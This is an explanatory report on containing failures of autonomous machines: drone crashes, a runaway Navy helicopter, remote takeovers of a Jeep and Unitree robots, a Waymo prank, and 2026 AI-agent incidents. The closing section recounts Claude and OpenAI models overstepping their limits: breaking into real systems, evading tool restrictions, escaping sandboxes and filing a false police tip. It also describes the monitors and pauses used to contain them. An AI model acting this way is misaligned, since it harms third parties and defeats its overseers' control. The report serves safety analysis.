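Amazon's pause was voluntary, but the company still needed approval for the update from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, according to heise online's *After a break of over two months*. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reports that on 12 March the FAA approved a demonstration test plan that validated the new software, including changes to altitude sensing. Deliveries had resumed by April.

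Amazon said the drones now combine several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident, but it declined to explain how. It had evaluated the changes over more than 5,000 test flights. By the rule of three, even 5,000 flights without a false landing would be consistent with a true rate as high as 0.06%. Amazon wants to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030, and at that rate 300,000 of them would involve a false landing. Flight counts alone therefore cannot show that the changes are safe enough. It would be more convincing to blow dust and spray water at the lidar, feed false heights into the software, and show that the motors keep running every time.

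### October 2025: two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. The crane was standing still. The times come from NTSB factual reports, which an independent website reproduces as NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) for the first drone and NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) for the second:

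| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 am | The crane arrives at the building site. |
| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction. |
| 7:30–8:00 | Workers raise the crane. |
| 9:47:24 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre. |
| 9:49:03 | Its data stops about 150 feet west of the crane. |
| 9:56:25 | The second drone leaves. |
| 9:58:04 | It begins to drop from about 200 feet. |
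| 9:58:08 | Contact ends about 160 feet east of the crane. |

The planned flight height was about 200 feet, and the crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197.3 feet. He thought the drones had hit it lower, between 150 and 165 feet. The second drone was flying east, and its data ended on the far side of the crane, so its four-second drop was probably the fall after the impact. A battery fire broke out on the ground, but nobody was hurt.

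Amazon's crews normally scanned twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The workers put up the crane in half an hour, soon after the morning scan, so it could have stood in the drones' path for about four hours before the next one.

The more serious failure for incident response came after the first collision. A second drone took off for the same airspace 7 minutes and 22 seconds after the first went silent in mid-flight. The crane operator had felt the first impact, stopped work and was examining the damage when the second drone arrived. The factual reports do not establish when Amazon noticed it had lost the first drone, or whether anyone considered holding the second.

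Holding the second drone on its pad would have delayed a customer's delivery by a few minutes. When a drone's data stops without explanation, the launch system should automatically block departures on the same route until someone knows why. Radio dropouts would cause some false alarms, but a drone on its pad needs no landing site and uses hardly any battery, so an operator can tolerate false alarms quite often. Even after the second drone took off, there were about 100 seconds to divert it.

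Amazon paused Arizona deliveries and said the next day that they would restart on Friday 3 October, two days after the collisions. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025) reported the plan while the FAA and NTSB were still investigating. According to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*, Amazon said an internal review had found no fault in the drones, and the company added visual inspections of the landscape.

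"No fault" is not very reassuring, because if both drones worked as designed, the design allowed them to fly into a crane in daylight with ten miles' visibility. Extra inspections shorten the time a new obstacle can go unnoticed, but they don't help a drone avoid one that went up after the last inspection. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quoted by FLYING, argued that two crashes into one obstacle pointed to "a systemic problem". The NTSB's factual reports give no probable cause.

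Amazon's drones have since hit smaller obstacles. In November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's garden, then successfully made a safe contingent landing. On 20 November 2026, in a suburb of Detroit, another drone hit a fibre-optic cable while climbing and lost a propeller. It landed on a neighbour's roof, tangled in power lines, and the electricity company had to cut power to a home to remove it, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. Federal regulators have opened an investigation, Betz (2026) reports in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*.

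### Lost link: the Fire Scout that flew towards Washington

Lost link is the loss of the radio connection between an unmanned aircraft and its operator. The Wuhan robotaxis could stand still when they apparently lost their connection, but an aircraft needs a procedure that the crew loaded before take-off, because nobody can send it a new one once the link is lost. Typically the aircraft waits briefly for the signal to return, then flies a set route to a set place and lands. The route has to be predictable so that air traffic controllers can keep other aircraft out of the way.

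On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing up to 3,150 pounds, at Patuxent River in Maryland. About 75 minutes after take-off, the operators lost contact with it. The helicopter should have returned to the airfield, but "that did not happen as planned," a Navy commander said, according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. It flew 23 miles north-west at 2,000 feet, into the restricted airspace around Washington.

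The helicopter flew beyond anyone's control for about 30 minutes, according to ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011). The operators then switched to another ground control station, regained control and landed it. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reported that the FAA knew by then that it was a Navy aircraft. When nobody can steer a machine, the only containment left is to warn the people in its path, and this works only if someone warns them early. No conflict with other air traffic was reported.

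The Navy blamed a software anomaly. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an operator action contributed. The Navy restricted Fire Scout operations afterwards, and FLYING's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* reported that the Navy had found and corrected the fault.

The return procedure was part of the aircraft's software, so a fault in that software could disable the procedure when the crew had no other way to control the aircraft. The second ground station helped because it gave the crew another way to reach the aircraft. An operator should test the lost-link procedure by cutting the link over empty ground, with a second station ready, and repeat the test after any update that could affect the procedure.

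### Confirming before an irreversible step

The Fire Scout's crew could keep trying because the helicopter was still flying, but the MK30s' software left nobody that chance. Before a system takes a step it cannot undo, it should confirm its own condition with a second source that is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

Invented figures show why the second source has to be different. Suppose that, after a bad update, a lidar falsely reports the ground on one approach in 10. Each of two squat switches falsely reports contact on one approach in 1,000, and the three sensors fail independently. If any two must agree before the motors stop, the chance of a false landing is:

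0.1 × (1 − 0.999²) + 0.9 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0002

That is about one approach in 5,000, compared with one in 10 for the lidar alone. If two more lidars running the same software replaced the switches, and the same drizzle caused the same error in all three, their readings would agree and the chance would still be one in 10. This would be another common-cause failure, but within a single machine.

Requiring all three sensors to agree would reduce the chance to one in 10 million. But a switch can also stick, and if each switch misses one real landing in 100, the motors would keep running after about 2% of landings. Spinning propellers can injure anyone who walks up to the drone, though on a fenced pad that is a much smaller danger than a fall from 200 feet. The system can also keep the motors at low power and alert a person to check the drone.

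The same rule applies to people. Before ending a flight remotely, an operator should check the aircraft's height and position against something other than the display that raised the alarm, such as radar or an observer. Sometimes there is no time to check, for instance when a drone is seconds from a crowded area, so operators need to decide before take-off which conditions justify ending a flight, and over which ground.

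Steps that are easy to undo need far less evidence. For example, one unexplained loss of signal is enough reason to hold the next drone on its pad.

### What US rules require

The US has no final general rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Part 107, the rule for small drones flown within sight, requires the pilot to brief all participants on emergency and contingency procedures before a flight. Amazon flies under Part 135, the rule for charter and other on-demand air carriers, with an exemption from provisions written for crewed aircraft. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) counts seven drone operators with Part 135 certificates. The FAA sets further conditions in each company's operations specifications, so a delivery company has to check its own approvals as well as the general rules for its contingency duties.

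The proposed Part 108, which the FAA published on 7 August 2025, would replace much of this case-by-case system. Operators would need approval for the area they fly in, have to meet preflight requirements and normally stay below 400 feet, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) adds that they would have to train staff, keep records and adopt cybersecurity procedures.

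Part 108 is not yet final. The FAA missed the 2 April 2026 deadline set by an executive order. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final text had been under White House review since 10 July and that Congress had set a deadline of 7 December. The text sent for review is not public, so operators cannot yet treat the proposal's requirements as settled.

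One disputed provision would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in some airspace. This would make lost-link procedures more important, because a pilot can give way safely only if the drone keeps to a predictable path, including after its operator has lost contact with it.

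## Remote takeover of cars and robots: Jeep in 2015 and Unitree in 2025

An intruder who controls a machine may work against the people trying to contain an incident, which nobody did in the road and drone cases. The intruder may restart the machine after it stops, falsify its status reports or lock its operator out. Security researchers demonstrated remote takeovers of a Jeep in 2015 and of walking robots made by the Chinese company Unitree from 2025 onwards.

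### A hacked car with a driver in it

On 21 July 2015, a magazine article described how researchers had remotely taken over a Jeep Cherokee. They could affect its brakes, steering, throttle and ignition, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), the regulator's closing summary of its investigation. They got in through the touchscreen radio, which had its own mobile connection, a link to the car's control systems and a communication port that was open by mistake.

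The Jeep was connected but not autonomous, and a person was driving it. Its manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, still faced the same task as a robot maker today. It had to contain a flaw in 1.4 million machines that other people owned and used daily.

The quickest protection came from the mobile carrier, Sprint. CISA's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA) Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015), an alert in the US cybersecurity agency's archive, explains that the researchers' attack required access to Sprint's network, which connected the vehicles to the internet. Sprint could therefore block the port on its network without any action by owners or dealers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) dates the block to 22 July, while the manufacturer's statement, hosted by Stellantis, gives 23 July.

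The block left open a short-range connection, which reached about 30 metres and was a risk only for the roughly 3% of owners who subscribed to a mobile hotspot. That connection was also closed by 27 July.

Fiat Chrysler also recalled the vehicles to update their software. FCA's *Important Safety Recall*, the letter to owners, gave them three options: download the update themselves, book a half-hour repair at a dealer, or wait for a USB drive in the post. The totals in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) show how long this took:

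| Report filed | Vehicles remedied | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 98.6% |

If repairs continued at a steady pace between reports, the average wait for a repair was between five and six months. Sprint's block took effect within two days of the article.

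The recall was still necessary because Sprint's block left the flaw in the car. The block protected only the route through Sprint's network, and only while it stayed in place. Anyone who found another way into the radio would have reached the same vulnerable software. The block served as containment, giving owners time to install the repair.

Mailing USB drives to owners teaches them to plug devices that arrive in the mail into their cars, and an attacker could exploit this habit by imitating the mailing.

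NHTSA also examined 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking. Twenty-six arrived after the magazine article, and most concerned the radio, navigation or air conditioning. Three described engine stalls and one described sudden acceleration. The agency found no confirmed hacking in the records, although a brief intrusion might not have left a trace in a car of that age. A manufacturer that announces a flaw should expect many such reports, and needs a way to identify the few that could involve steering or brakes.

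### Unitree: a flaw that could spread between robots

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in Unitree's four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and its humanoid G1 and H1. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) said that, to the magazine's knowledge, this was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

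A new owner uses Bluetooth to connect the robot to Wi-Fi. Unitree had built the encryption keys for this step into the software, where researchers could find them. Anyone within Bluetooth range who knew the keys could pose as the owner and gain full control of the robot's computer. All four models were vulnerable because they share the same firmware (built-in software), according to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the flaw's entry in a US government database.

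Makris warned that an attacker could end up with "an army of robots". An infected robot could use its own Bluetooth radio to find other Unitree robots within range and take them over in the same way, without anyone's help.

A carrier could not have stopped this the way Sprint did for the Jeeps, because two robots in the same room can connect directly. Traffic to the Jeeps passed through Sprint's network.

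TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that real-world spread would depend on how owners configure, update and use their robots. Bluetooth's short range also limits it. A robot alone in a university laboratory has no others nearby to infect, so the danger is greatest in a warehouse or factory with dozens of robots, or when someone moves an infected robot to another site.

The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. They made little progress, and in July the company stopped replying. Makris published the keys on X that month, two months before the full disclosure. Publishing them may have pressured Unitree, but it also helped potential attackers at a time when most owners didn't know about the flaw. Makris said the researchers had also tried to warn Nottinghamshire Police in England, which was testing a Go2, and that the force ignored them.

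On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners in the meantime to use only isolated Wi-Fi networks and disable Bluetooth. He added that an owner would have to hack the robot to secure it properly.

### Repairs in 2026

The published accounts do not show how many robots received the fixes Unitree promised in 2025. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, May 2026) describes a demonstration in which Benn Jordan ran commands on a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi setup. This is weak evidence that the fixes failed, because the robot may have been running old firmware.

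A better-documented case came in August, when Olivier Laflamme disclosed two new ways to take over the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. One began over Bluetooth and relied on Unitree's cloud service, which gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme showed that one robot could attack another, but The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that he tested this on only two robots in one room.

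This time Unitree cooperated. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that the company added the missing ownership check within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000, and that he praised the collaboration as nearly ideal. Like Sprint's block, the change protected robots without their owners having to do anything. It also left weaknesses in the robots themselves, and anyone who had already obtained a robot's key could still use that key.

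Repairing the robots took longer. When Laflamme published on 27 August, no one had verified a firmware version that fixed the flaws. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, which reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme had not tested it. In October, *CVE-2026-115995* (2026), an entry in the security company OffSeq's threat tracker, listed another critical flaw in the Go2, with no known attacks.

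SharkNinja, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, had an easier repair in July 2026 because it could fix the permissions in the cloud, so owners did not have to install anything. A researcher had found that someone with the digital certificate from one vacuum could send commands to other vacuums in the same region of Amazon's cloud. On some models, that person could also access the camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

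Many robot flaws have no confirmed repair. In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, published a database with 255 records specific to robots. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of them, or about half, compared with 90% for AI software. Some manufacturers may have repaired flaws without announcing it, but owners can't count on that, so a response plan has to work when no patch exists.

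### What to do after a suspected takeover

If a humanoid robot in a warehouse starts walking when nobody has given it a task, the cause could be a fault or an intruder, and the responders' first actions have to suit both.

Staff should first move people away. Laflamme puts the G1's weight at about 90 pounds and warns that an intruder could disable its collision detection, so nobody should step in front of it expecting it to stop. One person should keep it in view from behind a barrier, so that the others know where it is without relying on the robot to report its position.

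The next step is to make the robot physically safe by a means the attacker does not control. A stop button in a phone app is a poor choice, because the command travels over a network the attacker may be using and through software they may have changed. A hard-wired switch that cuts power to the motors avoids both problems. A humanoid will probably fall when it loses power, so the floor around it has to be clear. If nobody can reach the switch safely, staff can shut the robot in an empty room and let the battery run down.

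Once the robot is still, staff should isolate it. With a flaw like the one from 2025, the infection could spread over Bluetooth, so switching off the Wi-Fi is not enough. Staff also need to move the other robots out of range or turn them off, and ask the manufacturer to suspend the suspect robot's access to its cloud service.

Before anyone attempts a repair, they should preserve the logs by copying the robot's storage and collecting outside records such as the Wi-Fi router's log, the cloud service's list of logins and the warehouse's camera footage. Unlike the conveyor in NIST's exercise, a robot may run its motors and computer from the same battery, in which case the emergency switch can erase whatever was in memory. Losing that evidence is better than leaving the robot running near people.

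Staff should cancel the robot's old passwords, keys and accounts immediately, using a computer that has never been connected to the robot. They should give the robot new credentials only after replacing its software, because otherwise the intruder can read those too. If the robot stored the Wi-Fi password, they should also change that. Owners could not have replaced the keys built into the Unitree robots in 2025, so a robot with such keys has to stay isolated until the manufacturer changes them.

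Reinstalling trusted software is difficult if attackers can alter the update files. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an advisory from the group Austin Hackers Anonymous, describes a fixed key that protected Unitree's update files. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) confirms that an attacker could obtain the material needed to unlock them. An attacker who also found a way into the update process could install altered software. The group did not give Unitree private notice to prepare a repair, citing the company's past hostility.

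A robot's acceptance of an update file therefore does not prove the file is genuine. The owner's staff should get the file directly from the manufacturer and compare its digital fingerprint with one they have obtained separately. They also need a version without the flaw the intruder used, because a clean copy of the old version would leave the robot just as easy to take over.

Finally, staff should test the robot behind a fence before reconnecting it. They should check its emergency stop and collision detection, and confirm that it makes no unexplained network connections. They can then reconnect that one robot and watch it for a while before returning the others to service.

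### Why the robot's own reports are not enough

An intruder with full control of a robot's computer can also falsify the messages it sends, including reports that it is parked, that its battery is low or that an update succeeded. Makris warned that an attacker could hide a program in a Unitree robot's startup routine and secretly block new firmware from installing. Staff who relied on the robot's version number could return it to service while the intruder still had control.

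Comparing two reports does not help if both come from the same computer. The Cruise car registered its collision incorrectly, but its other recordings still showed what had happened. An intruder, however, can try to make the position, camera images and motor readings agree, so the operator's screens may look normal, as they did at the Saudi plant.

A separate device gives better evidence. For a vehicle, it could be a location tracker with its own battery and radio and no connection to the driving computer. If the car's own data shows it parked while the tracker shows it moving, the operator should treat the car as compromised until someone has inspected it. The tracker can fail too, but a false alarm requires only a phone call or a visit.

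An intruder could also make healthy machines report dangerous faults so that the operator shuts down the whole fleet.

### Why a fleet-wide stop command is a target

An attacker could misuse the emergency stop on Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, describes a flaw that let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi control it without logging in, with access to commands that included the emergency stop. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

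An attacker could therefore stop a robot its operator needed, or keep control of one the operator was trying to stop. INCIBE listed no fix when it published the advisory on 27 July 2026.

A command that stops a whole fleet multiplies the first danger. The Wuhan stoppage had no known attacker, but someone who gained access to such a command could deliberately cause a similar one at rush hour. Making the command easier for staff to use in an emergency also makes it easier to use for an intruder who has a staff member's password.

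An operator can limit the damage by stopping the fleet in stages. Suppose it divides 1,000 cars into ten groups and the command stops one group a minute. If staff notice and cancel a false order after three minutes, about 300 cars will have stopped. But a genuine order will take about ten minutes to reach the whole fleet, so the operator should begin with the cars closest to the danger. Stopping a single car can remain quick and simple, since a false order then does little harm.

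An intruder will cause less trouble with a stop command that makes each car leave the traffic lane and park than with one that makes it halt on the spot. Restarting the cars should require separate approval, so that an intruder who can stop them cannot also override a legitimate stop.

Protecting against a blocked command is harder. An operator can require each car to park unless it receives new permission to drive every few minutes, so an intruder can't keep the cars running simply by cutting off the operator. But a network failure would make the whole fleet park at once, so the design suits a warehouse with space for every robot better than a city with crowded streets. It also works only if the intruder hasn't altered the part of the car that checks for permission.

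### When isolation cuts off help

Sprint could block the Jeeps' open port without affecting anyone's ability to drive. In an autonomous machine, the connection an intruder uses may also carry remote assistance, software updates and the operator's stop command. The right moment to disconnect depends on what the machine will lose:

| Machine | What it loses with its connection | How to isolate it |
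|---|---|---|
| Jeep in 2015 | Nothing it needs for driving | Block the open port immediately |
| Humanoid in a warehouse | Updates and remote monitoring | Stop it physically, then disconnect it |
| Robotaxi in traffic | Remote assistance, the passenger's call line and the stop command | Get it parked, then disconnect it |
| Drone in flight | The operator's control | Land it first if the operator still has control |

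An operator can safely park a suspect robotaxi first only if its driving software is still sound. If an intruder is steering the car live, cutting the connection may be the best option, even though it leaves the passenger without a remote assistant. Any program the intruder has already installed will keep running, so the car needs a fallback on a separate computer that can brake and, if possible, steer to the roadside without using the compromised one. Without this fallback, the operator depends on police to clear the road around the car.

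The other cars in the fleet may have the same flaw but show no sign of an intruder. Disconnecting all of them could leave hundreds waiting in traffic for help that cannot reach them. It is safer to block only the vulnerable service, as Sprint did, while the cars finish their trips and park.

Before an incident, the operator has to set up a way to close the connection for software updates while keeping the one for remote assistance, or the reverse. Separate connections with separate keys allow this. A second modem adds cost, and both modems may still depend on the same mobile network. Separate keys on one modem would still let staff cancel access to updates without losing remote assistance.

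Updates create the same conflict over a longer period. Unitree owners who disconnected their robots from the internet in September 2025 reduced the risk of an attack, but the robots could no longer download the promised fix, so someone would have to deliver it another way. The Jeep recall shows that this can take a long time when it depends on individual owners, though a company with 20 robots in one warehouse could reach them all in a day.

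### Fifty Waymos in a dead end

Someone can also disrupt a fleet without breaking into it. One evening in San Francisco, Riley Walz, a software engineer who calls himself a "tech prankster", got 50 people to order Waymos to the same dead-end street at the same time. The prank took place in July 2025, according to SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead End SF Street in Prankster's DDoS Attack* (2025), though Hong (2026) reported it in Fortune in August 2026, in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same*.

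KFI AM 640's *Tech Prankster Sends 50 Waymo Cars to San Francisco Dead End* (2025) reports that the cars arrived and nobody got in. Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee, for a total of $250. Hong describes a pileup that led the company to disable rides until the next morning, presumably only around that street.

Walz called it a DDoS (distributed denial of service), in which many computers send so many requests that a service cannot respond normally. The name fits, but the customers used the app as intended and none gained control of a car, so this was not a security compromise. Replacing passwords or reinstalling software would not have helped.

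Waymo needed a limit on how many cars it would send to one place. The booking system could accept five pickups on a dead-end street, then ask further customers to walk to the nearest through road. The first five cars could still get in each other's way, but the other 45 would never enter the street. The limit would occasionally inconvenience people leaving a party. For a concert or a football match, the operator could raise it in advance and send staff to direct the cars.

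The prank was harmless because Walz chose a quiet street and the cars could leave. The same orders near a fire station could delay a fire engine, and in the booking system they would still look like orders from 50 paying customers. An operator should watch for unusual clusters of cars as well as intruders, and be able to close a small area to new bookings within minutes.

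## Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026: AI agents that went beyond their limits

In 2026, AI agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind Claude and GPT, acted on other people's websites and servers. Nobody had hijacked the agents. They were carrying out tests or training tasks that the companies and their partners had set, and they went further than anyone had intended. This was unexpected behaviour for the developers, but it was also a security compromise for the owner of any server that an agent had entered without permission.

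### What Anthropic disclosed

The most serious of Anthropic's cases came from cybersecurity tests in which a model is asked to break into a practice network. On 30 July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The outside partner that built the tests had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but had left the tests connected by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January.

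The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had similar trouble in its own tests of the model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute had connected the model to the internet on purpose, which was its standard practice then but no longer is.

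On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorted a milder set of cases into four groups. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that the owner had put behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

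The cases that Anthropic described in detail arose during tasks unrelated to hacking: web searches, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. Anthropic calls most of them "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

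Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact". It gave examples rather than a full list. It withheld the organisations' names because they had asked it to and because naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but outsiders can't check the company's judgement without the names. Philadelphia is an exception, because the police there spoke publicly.

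### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had the job of making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and performing them, Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases. Claude filled in and submitted the page's form, indicating that it might know something about one of the murders.

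The police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

The police said that detecting and reporting the tip took two months, a delay they called "unacceptable", The Business Times reported. Their statement said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Police officials also met Anthropic representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It had notified each government agency involved in its cases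 and briefed the White House.

The tip did little harm because it landed in the spam folder, which was not one of Anthropic's safeguards. A detective who received it might have spent days on it, questioned an innocent person or raised a family's hopes. Anthropic could have asked the police to delete the tip, but that would not have restored the detective's time or undone the effect of the call on the family. Companies should therefore consider what the action could have done, as well as what it did, when they rate the severity of such an incident.

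The assignment made trouble likely, because a model that performs made-up tasks on random pages will eventually find a form that has real consequences when submitted. Whoever wrote the assignment could have forbidden the model to submit anything, or run it on copies of the pages. Anthropic accepts that clearer wording about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of its cases. It adds that people give agents vague tasks every day, so clear wording cannot be the only protection.

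### Cutting off the live internet

Anthropic responded in October by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed its security and monitoring measures. It could act before it knew the cause, as Waymo did when it removed freeways from its cars' operating domain.

The suspension was much broader than the steps Anthropic had taken over the summer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, explains that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. For several weeks, the company also paused some of the riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Before restarting the tests, it built a classifier, a separate program that watches for attempts to escape the test environment. When the classifier detects an attempt, it blocks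 the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

That would probably stop an agent that was trying to break out, but not necessarily one that was filling in a form on a website it had been told to visit. The tip also came from a small model, so a pause limited to the most capable models would not have covered it. Suspending live access for every internal evaluation covers both cases.

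The main drawback is that testing yields less information. Tests that need live websites have to stop or use stored copies. With a copy, testers can see whether the model presses "submit" and no form reaches a real recipient, but copies go out of date and do not respond as real sites do. Anthropic's customers still use Claude on the live web, so if offline tests miss a fault, a customer may be the first to find it.

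In the spring, before any of these incidents came to light, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. The company admits that it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by other organisations.

### OpenAI's second escape

OpenAI's trouble also began in July, when models under test escaped a sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and introduced new monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and staff must pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm (Fortune,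 2026).

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model was practising search tasks on a stored copy of the web when it found a gap in the network restrictions, reached the public internet and used a public chatbot service. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

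Under the August rule, staff should have paused the run within 30 minutes of the alert, or about 45 minutes after the escape. The model ran for about two and three-quarter hours, two hours longer than the rule allowed. The failed shutdown cannot fully explain the extra time, because the rule also required people to step in.

OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to continue. The first assumption was false, but the second held. Writing down the assumptions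 separately made it easier to see what needed repair.

Before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm that the gap was closed and do more red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses). *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had already upgraded its security after July and that the upgrades had proved insufficient. It therefore needed stricter conditions than just closing the gap. Waymo also found that a fix had been insufficient when its cars entered closed freeway lanes after the June repair.

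### A halt within 35 seconds

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for three stages: research, use by employees and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

The strictest limits apply to research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI now trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out of the test environments. If a research model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. A central system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt the job. OpenAI does not claim that its environments are impossible to breach.

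Under the August rule, an alert could take 30 minutes and the decision another 30, so the 35-second halt would account for only about 1% of the time a run could continue. The automatic pause is the more valuable change because it removes the wait for a decision when a model reaches the internet. But an automatic stop had failed in September, so OpenAI should regularly trigger the new one without warning and measure the time from when a model crosses the boundary to its last action.

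The output of these research models also stops if Control Room itself becomes unavailable. This fail-safe design suits models in training better than a fleet of robotaxis, which can block streets when they stop. The company can resume halted training jobs from saved copies.

The limits are looser at the second stage. OpenAI tests whether the model follows its intended behaviour and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions, then lets employees use it with access to the internet and company systems. From then on, a missed alert can again lead to an action on someone else's website.

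### Stopping a job and stopping a car

An AI agent has no momentum, so ending its job is much safer than cutting the power to a car or a drone. But its actions may continue to have effects elsewhere after it stops.

| Step | AI agent | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Stop it | End the job at once, and accept that some work may be half finished | Bring it to a place where it can stand safely |
| Withdraw credentials | Cancel every password and key the agent held or obtained | Cancel an intruder's access, though the car may keep moving |
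| Close network access | Cut the agent off from outside systems | Wait until the car has parked, if it needs remote assistance |
| Notify those affected | Trace them through the records, since they may be anywhere | Call emergency services and help the people at the scene |
| Undo the effects | Delete or correct what the agent left behind, where possible | Clear the road and repair damage; nobody can reverse an injury |

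If the agent has opened an account, started a program on another computer or passed a password to a second agent, the account and password will still work and the program will keep running after the job ends. Responders therefore have to cancel credentials straight away, including any the agent acquired during the job, and then search for what it left running. They should keep the transcript of what the model wrote and did, because it is the best guide to where to look.

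Stopping an agent suddenly can also leave its work in a bad state. For example, an agent moving a customer's hotel booking might have cancelled the old reservation but not yet made the new one. Someone can fix that with a phone call, so it is usually better to stop the agent than to let it finish. The decision is harder if the agent runs a hospital's appointment system, because staff need a manual procedure ready before anyone stops it. If the agent controls a machine, such as a vehicle, responders have to make the machine safe first.

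A single irreversible action has to be checked before it happens, as with the Amazon drones that cut their own motors in the air. Claude's false tip was complete as soon as Claude submitted the form, so even halting it within a second would have been too late. An agent could be free to read any page but need a person's approval to submit a form, send a message, publish something or pay. Researchers have also tried building response procedures into the agents themselves.

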